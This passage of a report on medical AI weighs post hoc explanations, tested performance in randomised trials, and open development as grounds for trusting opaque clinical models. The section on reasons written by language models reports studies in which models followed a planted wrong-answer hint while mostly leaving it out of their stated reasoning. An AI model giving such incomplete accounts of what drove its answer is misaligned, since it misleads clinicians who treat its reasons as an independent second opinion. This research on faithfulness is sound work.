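Hatherley and colleagues concede that post hoc explanations only approximate an opaque model, but argue that they have at least three benefits. One is functional understanding, the ability to predict how changing the input would change the output. A doctor can have this without knowing what happens inside the model. Hatherley and colleagues cite the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that idealisations and simulations, though literally false, help scientists understand things. Physicists, for instance, learn a lot from imagining frictionless surfaces.

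Explanations can also improve accuracy. In one experiment, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with saliency maps than with the black box alone.

Explanations can also give clinicians evidence to justify decisions they make with the model. The 20 points for lactate would not justify treatment by themselves. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining such explanations with information about the system's reliability and with disclosure about its development, which Theunissen and Browning call "institutional explanations". A doctor could then tell a colleague that the alert depended on a lactate result she has confirmed, and that about 30% of such alerts have been right.

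Hatherley and colleagues also object to a double standard, since medicine relies on experts' reasons, which are often reconstructed after the fact too. They give the example of a manager who says they are rejecting a technical improvement because there is no money, but is really worried about how it would affect their own role. If there really is no money, that is still a good reason to reject it.

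They admit that a reason like this is an unreliable guide to behaviour, because the manager would still say no if the money appeared. This limits how far the comparison with people can excuse an unfaithful explanation. An explanation provides functional understanding only if it correctly predicts how the model would respond to a change. It need not describe every step inside the model, but it must be faithful to the model's behaviour.

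### Rationalisation and false hope

In a 2021 article, Babic and colleagues call post hoc explanations "fool's gold" that gives only "ersatz" understanding. They think these explanations are rationalisations, which satisfy a doctor's wish to question the model without helping the doctor understand it. Hatherley and colleagues respond to this article.

Hatherley and colleagues summarise a more extreme version of this criticism, which holds that an explanation matches the model's reasoning only by chance. That goes too far for LIME and SHAP, which calculate their results from the model's outputs on altered records. If the sepsis model ignored pulse, SHAP would give pulse no credit, provided it filled in omitted values in the usual way. But neither method shows how the model combined the findings internally, and a doctor may make up a medical explanation for that step.

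Ghassemi and colleagues, also writing in 2021, call current explanation methods a "false hope" for healthcare. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but not make decisions about individual patients. Users often cannot tell whether an explanation of a single case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. For example, if a saliency map highlights a kidney, the radiologist may assume that the network recognised the kidney, even if it responded to something else in the same place.

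Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mostly a problem with images, because a pixel means nothing by itself, while most entries in a health record have a clear meaning. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction. The doctor may also distrust a prediction if the explanation shows that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless. Doctors can report such problems, which may expose a fault that affects many patients.

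The reply is convincing for finding a wrong input or an implausible reason. It is less convincing for judging how much weight an input should get, which is hard even with a readable model. If a post hoc explanation gives lactate 20 points, the doctor must judge both whether 20 is reasonable and whether it accurately describes what the model did.

Cinà and colleagues accept that people misread explanations and favour those that confirm what they already believe. They compare this to researchers' misuse of p-values, which calls for better training rather than abandoning significance tests. They recommend a simple, readable model whenever possible, so their defence of post hoc explanations is mainly for cases where no such model is adequate.

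### Randomisation tests of saliency maps

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by randomizing the weights one layer after another and comparing the maps before and after.

The maps hardly changed for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values, or for its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in an image without any training. A radiologist could find such a map convincing because it outlines the organs neatly, even if the network had learned nothing about disease.

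In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. In their medical example, if an explanation stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, so these results don't count against saliency maps in general, although critics sometimes cite them that way. For some other methods, random weights scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, but the outline of the object remained visible. The new maps still looked similar to the old ones, so looking at a map is a poor way to judge it.

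*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. If a picture contains one object on an empty background, almost any method will highlight the object, whether or not the network is trained. The researchers therefore used pictures containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, because it highlighted the right object for each network and gave a visibly different map for an untrained one.

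A saliency map that changes when the model's weights are randomized can also be misleading. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps changed for every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, but suggested that random weights may simply make the gradients noisier.

These tests can give a reason to reject a method for a particular task, but passing them shows only that the map depends on the network, not that it highlights the right places. Nobody has a correct map to compare it with. A hospital buying software with saliency maps could reasonably ask which method produces them and whether the developer has run these tests on that network with medical images.

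### Disagreement between methods and causal misreading

Different methods can explain the same prediction differently. In the sepsis example, LIME gave lactate 23 points and pulse 18, while SHAP gave them 20 and 15. Removing one finding at a time would give them 30 and 25, which add up to more than the 35-point difference between the patient's risk and the baseline.

All of these figures accurately describe what the model did with the four records. They differ because the methods measure different things, and a doctor who sees only a bar chart with "lactate" at the top may not know which of these the chart shows.

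LIME alters the record at random, so its results can also vary from one run to the next. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it fairly robust to this randomness because it gives little weight to altered copies that differ greatly from the original, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Developers can run the explanation method several times and report how much the results vary. Hatherley and colleagues also suggest combining several explanations to make misleading ones less likely. Averaging many runs of one method should reduce random error, but the average of a LIME weight and a SHAP credit would have no clear meaning.

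Even a faithful explanation can mislead someone who reads it as causal. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP values describe associations the model has learned, and that a variable with a high value may be a stand-in for something nobody measured. Suppose a doctor sees that a fast pulse added 15 points to the model's estimate and gives the patient a drug to slow his heart. The estimate would fall from 40% to 15%, but the drug would not treat the infection, and it could harm him if his heart was beating fast to keep up his blood pressure.

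Likewise, a faithful explanation of a pneumonia model with the asthma fault described earlier would describe the model accurately but could mislead a doctor about the disease. Cinà and colleagues therefore hold that an explanation can be interpreted causally only if the model itself is causal, and that explanations in general are not evidence of what a treatment does.

### Reasons written by language models

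A language model can write out reasons for its own answer without a separate explanation method. Reasons written before the answer are called a chain of thought and may influence the answer, while those written afterwards are closer to a post hoc explanation. Both are easier to read than a chart of SHAP values, but they may be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

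*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's stated reasons are unlikely to result from real introspection, because the model generates them by the same process as its answers, without access to information about how it made the prediction. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer. Reading the reasons therefore cannot show whether they caused it. Researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes too.

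*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models answered 86% to 92% correctly. They had to quote words from the question in each reasoning step. The researchers then blanked out the material for one step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

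In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six other models and 150 questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed each concept from the question in turn. In one case, about a newborn with several birth defects, removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the cleft palate and small jaw did not. Overall, 23% of removals changed the answer, with a rate of 21% when the original answer was right and 40% when it was wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

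Much of this could be because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A good doctor could also lose one clue and still give the right answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* makes this criticism of the study by Afolabi and colleagues, because removing one step cannot show whether that step was unnecessary or repeated information found elsewhere. Repeated clues could also explain why right answers changed less often than wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues found the lowest rates on easy questions, where the remaining clues are most likely to be enough.

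*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), partly avoids the problem by also checking whether the written reasoning reflects a change to the question. They edited medical questions, for example by reversing the severity of a condition or changing the patient's age. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, a model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

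Across 11 models with public weights, neither the reasoning nor the answer responded to 73% of such edits. Two doctors who reviewed a sample found that the original answer usually remained defensible. But the reasoning should still have mentioned the new fact, and it did only about 10% of the time. Damaging the written reasoning also left accuracy almost unchanged in most of the 14 models tested.

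Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They distinguish this from misdescribing what drove the answer, and their tests do not establish that the reasoning does that. They note that decorative reasoning may still help a reader check the answer.

The clearest evidence of misleading omissions comes from another of Afolabi and colleagues' tests, which added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, usually changing their original answer. The hint almost never appeared in the reasons ChatGPT and Gemini gave, and it appeared in Claude's about half the time. Afolabi and colleagues also describe MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark that tests medical reasoning with seven kinds of hint. No model tested on it combined high accuracy with answers that both resisted the hints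 and disclosed them.

A direct hint like this is artificial, but a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis may have a similar effect. A doctor who reads the model's reasons could mistake them for an independent second opinion when the model has only repeated the letter's diagnosis.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Their test is close to what Hatherley and colleagues mean by functional understanding. A model answers a question about one person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A different model then predicts what the first would answer for a similar person, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, three of them medical. In most pairs, the two people differed in no more than two ways.

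The gain is the increase in prediction accuracy as a share of the possible increase. If the predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is (86 − 80) / (100 − 80), or 30%. Across the 18 models tested, it ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger, so a model's own explanations may contain information about it that outside explanations lack. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction.

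These results are compatible with the less favourable ones. A written reason can describe how a model tends to behave without having caused its answer. It can also be accurate about the patient's age but leave out a hint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests of faithfulness use different indirect measures, so they can disagree.

The evidence so far suggests that the reasons a model gives help somewhat in predicting what it would do with a slightly different patient, but that a doctor should not assume they mention everything that influenced the answer. This evidence comes from exam questions and short descriptions of people, not full patient records, and the studies did not include the strongest models available in late 2026.

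### Quotations and sources a clinician can check

An unfaithful explanation may still contain claims that a doctor can check. One of the questions Afolabi and colleagues used describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. If a model answers "Chediak–Higashi syndrome" and quotes these findings, the doctor can confirm that they are in the record and look up whether they fit the syndrome. Findings that pass both checks support the diagnosis, even if the model reached it some other way.

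Forecasts are different, as the sentences in an explanation of the sepsis alert would show:

| Claim in the explanation | How someone can check it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "His lactate was high this morning" | Look at the laboratory record | Whether the result is relevant |
| "High lactate is associated with worse outcomes in sepsis" | Read the cited source | Whether this applies to him |
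| "The lactate result raised the estimate most" | Change the result and run the model again | Whether the estimate is right |
| "His risk of sepsis is 40%" | Compare many similar predictions with their outcomes | Whether he will develop sepsis |

The doctor can check the first two claims at the bedside, which can expose an invented finding or a misquoted source. But all four claims could be true of a patient who never develops sepsis. An explanation may also include only the evidence on one side. If it left out a normal temperature, for instance, the doctor would have to read the rest of the record to notice.

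A language model's general medical claims are hard to trace if it gives no sources. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that addresses this. An ensemble of decision trees predicts whether a patient has diabetes, and LIME estimates which measurements influenced the prediction. A language model then retrieves relevant passages from StatPearls, a medical reference work, and uses them to explain the prediction in ordinary language.

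As a safeguard, the language model makes its own prediction, and the doctor sees its explanation only if that prediction agrees with the ensemble's. In a preliminary test, the ensemble was right 75% of the time and the language model 71%, and they agreed on 82% of patients. Since there are only two possible answers, both must have been right for about 64% of patients and both wrong for about 18%. So about 22% of the explanations that passed the safeguard (18 out of 82) would have used medical literature to support a wrong prediction.

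## The case for relying on tested performance

An explanation can be accurate and well sourced and still accompany a wrong prediction. People who prefer tested performance instead judge a model by how often it has been right and whether patients do better when doctors use it. If the results are good enough, they think a hospital may use a model that nobody understands.

### Medicine's record with unexplained treatments

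The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors already rely on treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know most of the relevant causes. Knowledge of disease is much patchier. London thinks that where causal knowledge is poor, it matters more that a method works than that someone can explain it, a view he traces to Aristotle.

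He also gives examples of explanations that led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements were more likely to develop the disease and more likely to die than those who did not.

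Evidence-based medicine generally ranks a good trial above mechanistic reasoning, which argues from how the body works to what a treatment should do. Some defenders of opaque models compare a model's explanation to mechanistic reasoning. They think an explanation can help improve performance or increase trust, but can't replace testing. *OASIS +*, which describes a model that predicts deaths in hospital, proposes that models should meet the same standard as medicines, and that clinicians should adopt a model if using it improves outcomes in a prospective trial.

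London thinks the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective was correct as a forecast of who would die under the hospitals' usual care. In his view, the mistake would have been to use it for a different task, deciding whom to admit. He would limit each model to the tasks for which it has passed tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He would also want a prospective trial comparing the model with standard care before hospitals adopted it.

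In the asthma case, though, a trial would have had to send some patients with asthma home to show that doing so was dangerous. The researchers found the fault by reading the rule, without putting anyone at risk.

### Reliability as a ground for trust

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give the position a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a model's output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may trust a dose because they have evidence that the program is reliable, even though none of them could trace the calculation.

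That evidence comes from four "reliability indicators", which Durán and Jongsma take from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can check the program against known solutions and experimental data. They can also use robustness analysis to test whether a result reflects something real or only an arbitrary modelling choice. The other two are the past successes and failures of similar methods, and the judgement of experts.

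The indicators can give conflicting results. The ovarian tumour models described earlier ranked patients well but did poorly on robustness, since their estimates for the same woman varied widely. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that the indicators support different degrees of trust and that others could be added, such as a measure of the model's uncertainty. They do not rank the indicators, so a hospital would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

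The sepsis alert used as an example throughout this report is right only about 30% of the time, not "most of the time", so an alert alone doesn't justify believing that the patient will develop sepsis. The estimate of risk can still be reliable. If about 30% of flagged patients develop sepsis, a doctor has good reason to believe that a flagged patient belongs to a group with a 30% risk.

Durán and Jongsma think explanations only move the problem from the model to the explanation. If a second program produces a heat map to show how a skin cancer model works, a doctor needs some reason to believe that the map shows this accurately, and the second program may be just as hard to follow. This is a fair objection to many post hoc explanations, but it does not apply to a point score, which needs no second program to explain it.

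Durán and Jongsma also separate trusting an output from acting on it. Suppose a reliable model predicts an increased risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups would say they were putting safety first, and a more accurate forecast might not settle their disagreement. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the reliabilist arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, including this gap between justified belief and justified action. In their response, Durán and Jongsma agree that how much weight an opaque model should have in treatment decisions remains an open question.

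### Why a sound model can look wrong

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025), from University Medical Center Utrecht, argues that people find it hard not to read explanations causally. Doctors may trust a model too much if its explanation fits what they already believe, or reject a good model if its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. The paper recommends basing trust on rigorous validation and on impact studies, which measure how a model affects the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

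Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, show how a good model could look wrong. They simulated hospital patients, some with kidney disease, and specified all the causes. In the simulation, older age raised the risk of kidney disease and insulin had no effect on it. They then trained an opaque model on 20,000 patients and tested it on 100,000 others. It had an AUROC of 0.80 and was well calibrated.

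According to SHAP, however, the model gave older patients a lower risk, and its most important predictor was a prescription for insulin. Both patterns were really in the data. Older people are in hospital for many reasons, so a younger patient there was more likely to have kidney disease. Insulin indicated diabetes, a cause of kidney disease that was not among the model's inputs. A doctor who saw the explanation might discard a model that worked or, much worse, advise a patient to stop taking insulin.

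The example also partly supports the use of explanations. The pattern with age probably holds only among hospital patients, so a family doctor who learned about it would have good reason not to use the model. Validating the model on the family doctor's own patients would reveal the same problem, but only if someone did it. Carriero and colleagues accept that explanations can help with auditing, and their warning about causal interpretations also covers readable models.

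### What a randomised trial of a model tests

Validation compares a model's predictions with outcomes. A randomised trial compares the outcomes of patients whose doctors use the model with those of patients whose doctors do not. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be similar in other respects, so a difference in outcomes too large to be a coincidence is probably an effect of using the model.

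A trial avoids the problem that treatment creates for accuracy studies. In the earlier sepsis example, treatment prevented 20 of the 50 cases, which made the alerts look less accurate. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group would find about 50 cases without the alerts and 30 with them. The hospital would know that the alerts were worth having, even though no one could say which 20 patients had benefited. A trial would also expose a harmful self-fulfilling prediction, whatever the model's AUROC.

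However, a trial tests the model together with everything around it, including the alert's threshold and wording, the staff's response and the available treatments. An accurate model may bring no benefit if nurses ignore its alerts or doctors have no effective treatment to offer. A poor model might seem to help if any alert, even a random one, made doctors look at patients more closely. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by choosing the comparison group carefully, for example by giving it alerts from a simpler model.

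### AI-supported breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of that reading. The software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for women who joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022.

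| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The trial aimed to show that this rate was no more than 20% higher with AI. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its goal narrowly, since the top of that interval was just under the 20% limit.

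The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group had 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, but The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, which includes no difference. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nonetheless reported a 12% reduction as a finding.

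The rise in sensitivity is clearer statistically but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. If there had still been 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78% (338 of 431). Many of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have appeared within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, but some may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Later screening rounds should help to show which explanation is right.

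Even if AI prevented no interval cancers, it reduced screen reading by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The trial also helps with the earlier problem that negative results are hard to check. When the software rates a mammogram as low risk, no second radiologist looks for what the first one missed, and the trial tested whether this was safe on average.

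It did so in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so less experienced ones might do worse. According to AuntMinnie, the study was the only randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening to have reported results when its final figures came out.

### Heart tracings and deaths in Taiwan

A trial in Taiwan is closer to the central problem because its model makes forecasts. The model uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. It is opaque both because deep learning models are complex and because its owner keeps the weights secret.

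Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors. In one group, the doctors received an AI report, with a warning if the patient's score was higher than that of 95% of a reference population. About a tenth of hospital patients had scores that high. The other group received usual care.

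Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the other group died, a difference of about 7 deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates over time, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99. The upper end of that interval is just below 1, which would mean no effect. Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, for whom the hazard ratio was 0.69. These patients also received more intensive care in the alert group than in the other group, which is consistent with doctors responding to the warnings.

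Lin and colleagues do not know exactly how the alerts prevented deaths. In the group without alerts, high-risk ECGs predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis as well as from heart disease, so a doctor who receives a warning cannot tell what is likely to go wrong. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart disease with the alerts and 2.4% without them. This reduction of more than 90% looks too good, since it is far larger than most treatments achieve. If each group had about 800 such patients, roughly 2 died of heart disease with the alerts and 19 without them, and numbers this small can easily exaggerate an effect.

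The trial is good evidence that an opaque forecast can help patients even though no one can check it at the time, but weaker evidence that the model had to be opaque. The trial compared the model with usual care, and the model's scores were partly correlated with age, heart rate and a simple early-warning score that staff can add up themselves. Alerts from the simple score might have saved some of the same patients.

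Another team should also repeat the trial, particularly because many of the researchers could profit from sales of the software. When the result appeared, Topol noted in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 published randomised trials of medical AI had made reducing deaths its main goal. In the 2026 systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, this trial was still the only one with a mortality benefit as its main result. *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system* (2025) builds on the trial but does not repeat it.

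### Trials that found little or no benefit

Some of the same researchers later tested a different ECG model, with more modest results. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, studied 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not heart specialists. The model screens for a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. When doctors received the model's alerts, they newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of patients within 30 days, compared with 1.1% without the alerts.

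The alerts seem to have helped doctors choose whom to scan. About 17% of patients in each group had a heart ultrasound. Among patients the model rated as high risk, 79 of 231 scans (34%) found the condition in the alert group, compared with 50 of 248 (20%) in the other group.

Deaths within 30 days did not differ between the groups (hazard ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). Thirty days may be too short for treatment of a weak heart to save many lives, and the researchers had planned the trial around diagnoses. Still, the trial shows that a model can improve diagnosis without a measurable effect on survival.

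A trial in England found no clear benefit even for diagnosis. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes how Hill and colleagues used a model to find people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, and offered them testing. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related condition in 5.63% of high-risk people in the group with the model and 4.93% of those in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

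Among high-risk people who took the test, the figure was 9.41%, about twice the rate under usual care. But the usual-care figure also includes people who would have declined the test, and they may differ from those who accept it, so the comparison loses the main advantage of randomisation. The review nevertheless concludes that AI consistently improved diagnosis in trials of early detection.

A language model also made little difference to doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a trial of 50 doctors covered by the 2026 systematic review. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The cases were standardised exercises, and much stronger language models have since appeared.

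### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A drug's molecule stays the same after its trial, but developers can change a model at any time. The MASAI trial enrolled its first patients in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. By then, hospitals may have been buying a newer version of the software. Unlike aspirin's effect, a model's accuracy also depends on how a hospital keeps its records. A new scanner or a change in how doctors order tests can alter the model's inputs and make its predictions less accurate.

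Reliabilists can partly answer this by monitoring models after adoption. London recommends regular audits, and Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI team, wants continuous monitoring wherever screening programmes introduce AI. But accuracy figures alone are not enough, because a useful model can appear to deteriorate when doctors act on its predictions. When a developer releases an update, a hospital could randomise patients between the old and new versions, which would test the update without denying anyone a tool that already works.

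An average benefit can also hide harm to some patients. Suppose a trial has 10,000 patients in each group, with these invented results:

| Patients in each group | Deaths without the model | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 in the majority | 450 | 350 |
| 1,000 in a minority | 50 | 65 |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 415 |

Deaths fall by 17% overall, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. They rise by 30% in the minority, but a rise that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the researchers cannot be sure that the model harmed anyone.

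Drug trials have the same problem, but researchers who know how a drug works have a better idea of which patients to check. If the kidneys clear the drug, for example, they will check patients with kidney disease. Researchers have fewer clues with an opaque model, and they can check only the groups they have recorded. The MASAI trial did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether the results differed between ethnic groups.

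The comparison's biggest weakness is that few models have been through such trials. The US regulator had authorised 1,430 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, while Topol counted 88 randomised trials in 2024. According to Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, the regulator authorised many of those devices based on past records from a single site. Tests on past records are also often poor. Cabitza (2026) criticises unsuitable thresholds, inadequate metrics and datasets that do not reflect real clinical settings, and *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models* (2026) lists incomplete reporting among the persistent barriers to using models in practice.

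By London's own figures, about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the final phase of trials fail there despite promising earlier results. If models fail at a similar rate, the comparison with drugs is a reason to distrust an opaque model that has done well only on past records.

### The defence of mechanistic reasoning

Mangalam and Kiyono object to judging methods by results alone. They complain that researchers increasingly treat mathematical methods like spells, asking which one scores highest without asking what it measures or why it should work. They want methods that people can read, partly to help people judge whether a method reflects real biology or a coincidence in the data.

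One example is the QT interval, an ECG measurement that helps doctors judge the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. It shortens as the heart speeds up, so ECG machines correct it for heart rate, but different formulas give different answers. Suppose a man has a QT interval of 360 milliseconds and a heart rate of 100 beats per minute, or 0.6 seconds between beats. Bazett's formula divides 360 by the square root of 0.6, which gives 465. Fridericia's uses the cube root and gives 427. With a common cut-off of 450 for men, only the first result is abnormal. Bazett's formula overcorrects at fast heart rates, so a doctor who knows that the machine uses it has a reason to doubt the abnormal result.

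Mangalam and Kiyono think doctors need the same kind of knowledge about opaque models. Validation measures a model's average performance, but a doctor has to treat one patient. If a model gives a stable-looking patient a 73% risk of sepsis, they argue, the right response depends on whether that figure reflects an early change in the patient's vital signs or a quirk of the training data. They add that people can often repair a method they understand when it fails, but can only replace an opaque one.

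A reliabilist can reply that reading a model does not guarantee that it is right about one patient either. More testing can make the average more relevant to that patient. If the hospital knows how often alerts are right for patients who look stable, the doctor can use that figure instead of the one for all patients. In the earlier example, the risk was 12% rather than 30%. Mechanistic reasoning needs testing too. Radical mastectomy had a plausible mechanism, and finding the bias in Bazett's formula required measurements from real hearts, not just reading the formula.

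The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mangalam and Kiyono accept an opaque model only when serious attempts at a readable one have failed, the opaque model performs substantially better, and researchers have probed its behaviour thoroughly. They imagine a readable model that detects 75% of cardiac arrests in intensive care and an opaque one that detects 85%. Before accepting the opaque model, they would want to know how its predictions change with its inputs and what its mistakes have in common. Durán and Jongsma could count the results of those checks as evidence of reliability.

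People still disagree about what to do where nobody has tested a model. A doctor who understands Bazett's formula can be wary of it in any patient with a fast heart rate, even at a hospital that has never tested it. Users of an opaque model get no such warning until someone finds the conditions in which it fails. London therefore wants developers to look for those conditions before a model reaches patients, but they can only test the ones they think of.

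## The case for opening up how models are developed

Developers can test a model only under the conditions they think of, and outsiders may think of others, but only if they know how the model was made. Supporters of open development argue that a hospital can have good reason to rely on an opaque model if the hospital knows who built it, whose records supplied the data, what the model predicts, how its makers tested it and where it failed. This information helps the hospital judge whether the model suits its patients and the decision they want to use it for.

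### Institutional explanations

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, use the term "institutional explanation" for an account that gives clinicians reasons to rely on a system in their own setting. It covers what the makers were trying to achieve, how clinicians shaped the design, what the accuracy scores mean in practice, and who will audit the system later.

Some supporters of opening up model development think that post hoc explanations and accuracy scores both depend on an account of how the model was developed, because neither means much to a doctor who has no grounds for trusting the people who produced them. In a comparison they borrow from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, patients agree to delicate surgery because they trust the years of training, the certification and the professional oversight behind the surgeon. Without that trust, even a well-written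 consent form would not reassure them.

One example is a Google system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs. It was about 90% accurate on the sharp, well-lit and centred images its developers used. In real clinics, many photographs were blurred, dark or off-centre, and the system often could not read them, which made extra work for the nurses. A clinic that knew what the developers' images looked like could have compared them with its own before buying the system.

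An institutional explanation can also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a model from Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although no one had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at first, when doctors had little other guidance. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, and doctors knew much more, so the original reasons for using the model no longer applied. Theunissen and Browning therefore want developers to state what they are unsure of and when they will next audit the system.

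Theunissen and Browning also discuss the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. Doctors needed to know that the model predicted deaths under each patient's usual care. They could have learned this from one sentence in the documentation, but not from a post hoc explanation that named asthma as the main reason for a low risk.

Developers cannot disclose a fault they do not know about. Theunissen and Browning doubt that an interpretable model would have helped the doctors, but the researchers on the original project found the problem by reading a rule. Open development therefore works best alongside methods that find faults.

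Patients may need this information too. Theunissen and Browning describe a woman whose cancer had been removed after gruelling chemotherapy. Her doctors told her that, according to an AI system, another round would make the cancer much less likely to return. They could not tell her how the system had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it, but they pressed her to accept its recommendation. She had to weigh a lower chance of recurrence against more months of misery without knowing how reliable the prediction was.

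### Sepsis Watch

Clinicians helped develop the opaque model behind Sepsis Watch, a system built at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. By the hospital's definition, more than 20% of adults admitted through its emergency department develop sepsis, and about two-thirds of cases occur within the first 24 hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes a deep learning model that uses laboratory results, vital signs, medications and patient history to estimate the chance that a patient will meet that definition within the next four hours. The model was developed with data from 42,000 hospital stays and updates its estimates every hour.

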